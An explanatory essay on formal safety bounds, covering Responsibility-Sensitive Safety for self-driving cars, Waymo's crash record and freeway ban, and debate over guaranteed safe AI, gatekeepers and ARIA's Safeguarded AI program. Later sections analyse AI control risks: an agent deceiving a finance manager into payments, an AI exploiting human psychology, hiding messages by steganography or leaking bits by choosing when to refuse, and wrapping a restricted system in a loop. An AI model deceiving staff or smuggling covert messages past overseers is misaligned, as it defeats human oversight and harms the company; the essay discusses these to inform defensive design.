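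Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the Intel subsidiary Mobileye, uses a limit based on what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules for a self-driving car:

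- Keep far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another one.

The rules also have to be useful. Under one possible rule, a car could change lanes only when nobody behind it would have to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule as too cautious for most societies, because the car would block traffic.

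### The following distance

For the first rule, imagine the worst moment for the front car to brake. The rear car is accelerating as hard as it can, and continues to do so until it reacts. It then brakes only as hard as its maker can guarantee, while the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car needs a gap of

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, T is the reaction time, A is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking rate, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

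The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and they equal the distance Platzer and Quesel require for a train. The last term is the front car's stopping distance. Comparing the places where the two cars stop is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After the moment when their speeds are equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

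Suppose both cars are moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with T = 1 s, A = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 31.5 m and speeds up to 33 m/s. It needs another 136.1 m to stop, for a total of 167.6 m. The front car stops in 56.3 m, so the gap has to be about 111 m.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to brake by at least b after its reaction time, until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, so the next one starts from a safe gap too. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B or rolls backward.

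The value of B largely determines how useful the bound is. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would have to be about 168 m. The table shows how many cars a lane could then carry, assuming each is 5 m long. For comparison, it includes a German rule of thumb, described in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which sets the gap in meters at half the speed in km/h.

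| Basis for the gap at 30 m/s | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| German rule of thumb | 54 m | 1,830 |
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| Front car brakes at up to 12 m/s² | 130 m | 800 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 168 m | 630 |

Even the 111 m gap would halve the number of cars compared with the rule of thumb.

### A neighbor who might swerve

A larger gap does not help against a car in the next lane. If two cars are a meter apart and one swerves toward the other at 2 m/s², it crosses that meter in one second, the entire reaction time in the example. Driving more slowly doesn't help either, because the neighbor can match any speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that avoiding such situations altogether "amounts to staying in the parking lot". If the model allows any neighbor to swerve at any moment, no positive speed is safe, and the bound is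 vacuous, like the one that only a parked train satisfies.

RSS avoids this by assuming that neighbors behave reasonably. Intel's suggested values let a neighbor accelerate sideways at up to 0.2 m/s² for a two-second reaction time, after which it must correct at 0.8 m/s² or more. It drifts at most 0.4 m while accelerating and 0.1 m while correcting, for a total of 0.5 m, which is the space between a 2 m wide car centered in a 3 m wide lane and the lane's edge. Intel acknowledges that cars can swerve much harder than that, but it chose the values so that cars in neighboring lanes could pass each other.

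The guarantee is therefore that a car that follows the rules will not be to blame for an accident, though another driver may still hit it. If every road user followed the rules and kept within the assumed limits, there would be no accidents, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". Althoff, who computed reachable sets for power grids, uses a similar exclusion for traffic. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), his method computes where other road users could go, but leaves out behavior that would make them solely responsible for a crash.

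Some crashes may be nobody's fault. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the front car in the example brakes that hard, perhaps to save a child, a rear car that kept 111 m away and responded exactly as the rules require could still hit it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

### Formal checks of the rules

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verified the safe following distance between cars with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used for trains and aircraft. Their loop invariant is that the rear car, braking as weakly as allowed, would stop behind the point where the front car, braking as hard as allowed, would stop. They also proved that with any shorter gap, some behavior that the model permits leads to a collision. They proved both results for cars approaching head-on in the same lane too, where both must brake.

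Within the model, the 111 m bound is tight, so better mathematics could not shorten it. It is longer than the German rule of thumb because of the model's assumptions about brakes and drivers. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion for future work. That case is harder because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The rear car would stop in a much shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car starts braking later and is briefly faster than the front car, so it needs a gap of about 9.6 m to avoid hitting it while both are still moving. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

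This does not contradict the proofs, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, like Strauss and Mitsch, assume that B is larger than b. An engineer who uses the formula without checking that condition has no guarantee.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends this kind of proof to intersections. RSS splits a safety claim into a theorem that no collision will occur if all vehicles follow the rules, and an assumption, which is not proved, that they do follow them. The paper considers the assumption reasonable because the rules are mild and a car's safety system can enforce them. The second reason applies only to automated cars, since human drivers have no such system.

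### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values cannot be derived from physics, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard listing the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars have to consider. It covers only "reasonably foreseeable" behavior. In an overview, IEEE (2022) contrasts this with assuming that someone could jump into the road at any moment.

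*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard's assumptions concern only motion, and that regulators or manufacturers still have to refine them. A companion document to the standard, IEEE (2024), gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction.

It also does not guarantee that two cars are safe together when both meet it, according to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026). For example, one manufacturer might assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², while another sells a car that does.

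Several groups have taken the values from recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, followed the method in IEEE 2846 to extract limits on road users' motion from a public dataset. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from vehicles' past trajectories instead of using fixed values, partly to avoid too much caution.

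A single recording of a driver exceeding an assumed limit proves that the limit is too low, but no number of recordings can prove that nobody will ever exceed it. A driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard when a deer runs into the road.

Researchers also adjust the values until the result looks like normal driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies the RSS distance to drone recordings of German highways. It sets the rear car's guaranteed braking rate at 6 m/s² so that the distance roughly matches the German rule of thumb. With a reaction time of 0.6 s and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the formula gives 53 m at 30 m/s, less than half of the 111 m in the example. The front car's maximum braking rate is 8 m/s² in both cases. The 53 m gap is practical, but it is safe only if the rear car can react within 0.6 s and brake at 6 m/s²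 or more.

### Ice, boulders and hidden children

Koopman and colleagues object mainly that no single set of values works in all conditions. They calculated the gap needed between two cars at 25 m/s with a reaction time of half a second. The rear car needs about 40 m when both cars have good brakes and a dry road, but 695 m if only the rear car is on ice. A car that always kept the longer distance would be safe, but hardly anyone would want to use it. Two of the three authors worked for a safety consultancy and the third for Intel, which funded the work, so the criticism did not come from a hostile competitor.

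They also list events that break the assumptions. A boulder can fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could. A car can slide backward down an icy hill, or a truck can spill a load of slime eels and make the road slippery. The lead car can also swerve and reveal a much slower car just ahead.

Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry highway at 55 mph, and to prove a separate safe distance for each. The car then has to recognize which category it is in. Each proof holds within its category, but the car's choice of category is only probably right.

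Koopman and colleagues apply the same idea to people. There might be a child behind any parked car, but if cars always drove as though there were one, there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". They suggest that the car raise its estimate of the risk when it detects children nearby, and slow to a crawl if a ball rolls into the street. This is sensible, but it means accepting a small risk whenever the street looks empty. The part of the safety argument that depends on human behavior therefore rests on probabilities, and a proof about braking cannot supply them.

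### Waymo's injury record

The alternative is to count crashes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider hopeless. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They don't trust simulation either, because a new version of the software might confuse human drivers in ways the simulator does not model.

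Driverless cars have still covered far too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is less than 1% of 30 billion. The company does not report a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to compare.

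| Type of crash | Waymo (per million miles) | Human drivers (per million miles) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 841 more injury crashes. The human figures come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates, weighted toward the places where it drives most. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust the other two rates.

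An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. It analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 through 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but more in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they run through June 2026 and exclude crashes without injuries.

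Waymo counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, so its record includes collisions that the RSS guarantee does not cover. This probably helps explain why its rear-end crashes show a smaller reduction than its intersection crashes. Waymo had 15 vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but if most of these were human drivers hitting a robotaxi from behind, they could have happened even if the robotaxis followed RSS perfectly.

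The record is therefore strong evidence that these cars cause or suffer fewer injuries than human drivers on the same kinds of street. Because it comes from driving around real people, it doesn't depend on assumptions about how they behave. But it is an average over many software versions and over cities with almost no snow, and it sets no limit on what a car might do in a particular situation.

### Construction zones on the freeway

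In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May, and earlier restrictions and corrections had not solved the problem.

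Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California.

The injury record could not have revealed this danger. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone does not appear in it.

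A proof based on the RSS following distance might not have prevented the incidents either. A car can keep a safe distance from every truck in a closure it should not have entered. To rule this out, engineers would have to add closed lanes and police instructions to the safety specification, and the car would have to recognize cones, signs and patrol cars reliably. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors.

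A few incidents were enough for the DMV to establish that the fault existed and that the earlier corrections had failed, but they do not show how often the fault occurs. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo cannot use driverless trips on California's freeways to show this, so the evidence will have to come from simulations, closed tracks or roads elsewhere.

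## Whether such bounds can cover AI acting among people and institutions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety depends on an assumption about drivers, but engineers can write equations for how a car moves. An AI system that writes to customers or spends a company's money acts mainly through people, and nobody has equations for how people respond. Some researchers still hope to prove at least partial safety bounds for such systems, while others think this approach cannot work outside a few well-understood fields.

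### What the successful fields have in common

The useful bounds on trains, aircraft, reactors and grids came from problems with most of these features:

- Few state variables. The check of ACAS X covered seven quantities, and the enzyme network has six concentrations.
- Known laws with measured parameters. Newton's second law gives the form of the train's equation, and test runs give the brake force.
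- Bounded disturbances. The track is never steeper than a stated maximum, and the pilot responds within five seconds.
- A safe state to fall back to. A train can stop and stay stopped.
- Control over the actuators. The train's controller applies the brakes itself.
- A specification written in the model's own variables. The rule z ≤ m mentions only the train's position and the end of its authority.

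Where a feature was missing, the guarantee was weaker or did not apply. Aircraft cannot stop in midair, and at billions of grid points no advisory was provably safe. TCAS could only advise the crews over Überlingen, and one crew obeyed the air traffic controller instead. In Virginia, the size of the disturbance depended on settings in customers' equipment. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, which a rule about following distance does not cover.

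The list describes successes so far. It does not prove that a system without these features can never have a useful bound.

### An agent that pays bills and sends emails

Suppose a small company lets an AI agent pay invoices through its bank and exchange emails with suppliers and staff. The table checks each of these powers against the list. All figures in this example are invented.

| Feature | Payments | Emails |
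|---|---|---|
| Few state variables | Yes: the amount paid to each supplier this month | No: the text of every message, and what each reader knows and believes |
| Known laws | Yes: a payment lowers the balance by its amount | No: no equation gives a reader's reaction |
| Bounded disturbances | Yes: an invoice can ask for any sum, but the bank enforces a limit | No: anyone can write to the agent, perhaps to deceive it |
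| Safe state | Partly: the agent can stop paying until bills fall due | Partly: it can stop writing, but readers may already have acted |
| Control over actuators | Yes: the bank carries out only permitted payments | No: each reader decides what to do |
| Specification in the model's variables | Yes: approved payees and maximum amounts | No: "mislead nobody" is not a statement about the text alone |

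The payments are much like the train. If the bank lets the agent pay only 40 approved suppliers, at most £500 each a month, the agent cannot pay out more than £20,000 a month. This limit holds whatever the agent's neural network does, even if an outsider tricks it. If genuine invoices come to £12,000 a month, the limit is £8,000 more than the company needs, which many companies could accept.

Now suppose the finance manager can pay out the company's entire balance of £2 million. The agent might write to the manager that a supplier has changed banks and urgently needs a transfer. A sound model has to cover every response the manager might make, including paying. The bound on the company's losses then rises from £20,000 to £2 million, which is vacuous because that is all the money the company has. To get a lower figure, someone has to assume, for example, that the manager always phones the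 supplier first.

Emails written by an AI are hard to bound mainly because a small change in wording, such as adding the word "not", can reverse an email's effect. A train's braking distance changes smoothly with its speed, so one inequality covers infinitely many possible speeds and positions. Nobody has found an inequality that sorts safe emails from dangerous ones. The number of possible emails is a lesser obstacle, even though a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words.

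### What the advocates propose

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name guaranteed safe AI for the combination of world model, safety specification and verifier described at the start. They grade world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws.

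Parts of one system can be modeled at different levels of rigor. An engineer might model a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around it less so. According to the paper, social phenomena cannot be modeled with the same rigor.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author, concentrates on gatekeepers, which stand between an AI system and the equipment it would use. The AI's computation is unrestricted, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. People therefore need to trust only the checker, the specification and the model, and do not have to understand the AI.

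A gatekeeper can also use a whitelist, as in Omohundro's example of a machine that makes DNA to order and accepts only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then concerns only strings of letters, because the board has already judged the biology. The company's list of 40 approved suppliers works the same way. But the DNA machine also refuses every harmless sequence that the board has not yet considered, including most of those in new research.

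Nora Ammann, another co-author, has answered many of the critics. She argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that only puts a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and she does not present it as a complete answer to the risks of AI. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and research management, where scientists already understand much of what happens. Many such narrow applications could protect critical infrastructure from attack by people or by AI.

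### Whether the model matches the world

The best-known reply is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Responding to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Jobst Heitzig similarly argued that because all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees in reality.

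Ammann responds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others check them. The proof for New York's Flushing line supports her point, since writing down the assumptions exposed a gap between what drivers could see and what the track equipment could detect. But the project also gives Hatfield-Dodds some support, because about half the work went into plain-language discussions with the designers, which is close to asking directly what could go wrong.

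Hatfield-Dodds has also called it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous approximations are feasible for AI. They are feasible for freight trains, where the verified controller stopped 332 feet short of its limit in simulation. Behind the remark is a more specific complaint that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are possible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's narrow applications only partly answer this complaint. They could make a grid or a bank harder to attack, but they leave out the general-purpose assistants that many people use every day.

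One of Ammann's own examples shows how easily a model that is good enough in practice can be mistaken for a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated this contact with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most human players. Ammann notes that nobody has certified how large the error of this approximation can be. The rough model was very useful, but a safety proof would also need a limit on its error.

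Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee itself. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the company's agent takes 200 actions a day, and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee is 98% for one day. After 250 working days it falls below 1%, although the agent may be much safer. To guarantee 99% for the year, ε would have to be about 1 in 5 million. Railway engineers can test brakes many times to estimate how often they underperform, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish a figure like 1 in 5 million for people's reactions to emails.

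The paper's remedy is to verify the system for a short period and switch it to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. That works if the system can reach a safe mode before the period ends. The company's agent can stop sending emails at any time, but stopping does not undo a transfer the finance manager has already made.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that anyone who believed in the guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system during operation. This objection is weaker, because a proof about a train holds only if the brakes work as assumed, and a runtime monitor can detect worn brakes, so it makes sense to have both. The objection does count against the word "guaranteed", which suggests that there are no conditions.

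Andrew Dickson, another critic, illustrates those conditions with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

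### Whether a virus can enter a cell

In a 2023 paper, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson thinks such a proof is far out of reach. He argues that to predict how a new virus affects a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

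The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of the genetic material in the human body is still unexplained.

Ammann replies that nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a virus cannot infect it. A virus has to get into a cell first, so scientists could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometers. If no pairing lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone.

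With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, for example, the test would have to check 30,000 pairs. That is a lot of chemistry, but far less than in 36 trillion cells over several years. The test would also reject some useful products, such as gene therapies that have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts such false alarms in exchange for soundness. She says the full system she has in mind, which would also store antibodies against each potential threat, is too hard for current science.

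Her reply shows that a safety proof needs less detail than Dickson asks for. But the calculation for each pair must also be sound, and a program that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins interact gives only an estimate. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A model that omits this route has the same kind of gap as a model of the T2 reactor that omits the solvent reaction.

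Omohundro uses the whitelist to avoid both difficulties, and says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out for itself which sequences are safe. His version is much easier to prove, but it is a smaller claim because the biosafety board still judges what is dangerous.

### Bounding what people do

Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because it could exploit human psychology. One critic asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Most of the disagreement over whether safety bounds can cover AI acting among people is about this question.

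Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this point, since a model that predicted people accurately, and that others could also understand, would itself amount to a general AI. They propose instead to model each person as a set of possible behaviors. Such a set is easy to make sound, but if it includes everything the finance manager could do, the bound is the whole bank balance. Heitzig doubts that probabilities suit human behavior and prefers to reason from the worst case, which gives the same bound.

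The paper also argues more generally that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for an AI to do that, it should be predictable enough for people to model. But an attacker needs much less predictability than a defender does. Someone who sends a fraudulent invoice to 1,000 finance managers may know from experience that about five will pay, which is enough to make a profit. A safety proof would have to cover all 1,000 managers.

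Ammann makes an exception for averages over large groups, which are easier to predict. Suppose a grid serves 1,000 large customers of 4 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting during a fault. If they act independently, about 10 will disconnect, and almost never more than 25, so the operator can plan for a loss of 100 MW. If they all use the same equipment with the same settings, they may all disconnect together, and the loss is 4,000 MW. Virginia's data centers behaved more like the second case. An AI system that sends similar messages to thousands of people could also make them act together, and a model that assumes independent choices would then fail.

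Companies and public bodies already limit people's actions without having to predict how they think. If the bank requires a second signature before the finance manager can pay out more than £10,000 a month, an email that deceives only the manager can cost at most £10,000. The total limit, including the agent's own payments, is then £30,000 instead of £2 million. But the agent might deceive both signatories, so to keep the lower limit, the company would also have to control whom the agent can write to or what it can write.

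### How much a restricted AI can still do

Ammann proposes some restrictions of this kind. An AI could hide a message in an answer that looks correct, which is called steganography. To limit this, she suggests asking only questions with exactly one right answer and having the AI prove that its answer is right. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information per question.

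A van with seven deliveries can make them in 5,040 orders. If the company asks for a good route, the AI may be able to choose among hundreds. If it asks for the shortest route, with ties broken alphabetically, there is only one answer. By comparison, a free choice of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry more than 1,300 bits. Even when each question has only one answer, an AI that is asked 1,000 questions could in theory send 1,000 bits by choosing when to refuse. That is enough for about 125 characters of text, but so many refusals would probably attract attention.

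A letter to an unhappy customer has no single correct version, so an AI restricted to answers that do could not write one. The critic who asked about psychology also asked how much economically valuable work would fit such restrictions. If a large share fits, a company could get most of the benefits of AI without letting it write freely to anyone, but if the share is small, few companies will accept the restrictions while their competitors do without them. Ammann would let a company cap the amount of information in an answer instead of requiring a single correct one.

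Hatfield-Dodds expects the restricted systems to be outcompeted. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that ordinary software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restrictions are also easy to undo. If a system only answers questions, someone can ask it for the best action, request the answer as robot commands, and run those commands in a loop.

Omohundro proposes protecting the equipment, whatever AI is trying to use it. He expects small, freely available models to become dangerous too, so he wants banks, laboratories and data centers to have their own gatekeepers. This deals with the loop, because a gatekeeper at the bank checks each payment no matter where the request comes from. Competition remains a problem, since a gatekeeper protects only the institutions that install one, and it cannot check the messages that reach the finance manager by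 other routes.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to be so expensive that few organizations could afford them. Ammann gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and says such work took a great deal of labor and was hard to automate. She predicted that AI would change this, noting that in a single year AI systems went from proving 26% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, to proving 63%. GPT-5 later found one of Kabra and colleagues' train proofs for $7 in model fees.

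Even a proof that takes little effort to produce covers only what it states. If an AI proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any message up to a set length, the proof does not show that the program computes the right answer or that the chip it runs on works.

Software is unusually well suited to proof because most of the model already exists. The rules of a programming language define what each instruction does, much as Newton's law defines how the train moves. No comparable model exists for the effects of the agent's emails, so a faster prover would not help there. Even for software, proving that no message can crash a program is much easier than proving that the program never sends a message that crashes another one, because the second proof would need a model of every program the first might contact.

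Omohundro has argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has can be proved. The theorem applies to statements that follow from a given set of axioms. For the train, the axioms are the equations of motion and the brake figures. Nobody has written down axioms for the finance manager, so the theorem does not show that a proof exists.

AI might also help write the models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as probabilistic computer programs, or that an AI could compare many possible theories with the data. Ammann wants AI to propose parts of a model and search for surprising consequences, while human experts stay in charge. If AI did all the work, its mistakes or deliberate deception could end up in the model.

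Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would transform modeling in time. Experts have worked on models of physics and biology for decades, he argued, so adding AI that only matched them would not make a sudden difference. He thought superhuman AI might, but that it would come too late. His timing may prove too pessimistic. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected.

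His distinction between proofs and models still matters, because mistakes in a proof are much easier to catch than mistakes in a model. When Kabra and colleagues used GPT-5 to prove theorems about trains, the proof checker KeYmaera X rejected every faulty step, but the researchers had supplied the equations for the train. No checker can detect from the equations alone that a force or a reaction is missing. Someone has to compare the model with the world, which for a chemical recipe can be done in a sealed test cell.

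People are harder to test than physical parts because they adapt to the system. A cautious controller does not weaken a train's brakes, but Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Similarly, a finance manager who has read a thousand accurate emails from an agent may well stop phoning suppliers to check, and then the assumption behind the lower bound no longer holds.

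Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, similarly concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. She writes that for subjects such as epidemiology and the economy, researchers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which means a model could be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the economy.

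The plan also leaves open Dickson's earlier question of how a customer who receives a proof about a machine can know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann had suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, and she now lists the problem among those that need further research.

### ARIA's program

The research plan belongs to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

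Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the program. He had expected to choose none of the applicants because he thought general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

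ARIA then canceled the second round of demonstrations in physical systems. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced faster than expected, and ARIA could no longer assume that dangerous models would stay out of public hands. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about whether people will accept restrictions on AI.

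The first round of demonstrations has produced mostly groundwork. ARIA highlights a team led by the start-up HASH that is working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's account gives no proved limit for a working supply chain that could be compared with the undershoot of a train or the certified load of a grid.

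A supply chain would have been a good test because it combines stocks and deliveries, which are easy to count, with the decisions of buyers and suppliers. The second round might have shown how loose a bound becomes when a model includes both. ARIA canceled the round because of the pace of AI, not because a proof had failed, so the cancellation is not evidence that such bounds are impossible. Some of the theoretical work continues, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents "in the world", which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active.

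The program now concentrates on cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence that proofs help. In HACMS, an earlier American military research program, verified software withstood attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system.

According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams can apply to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and will have to state which attacks the proofs cover. A separate team will then try to break each system. If ARIA lets the testers go around a proof's assumptions, for example by deceiving an administrator, the results should show how often such attacks succeed.
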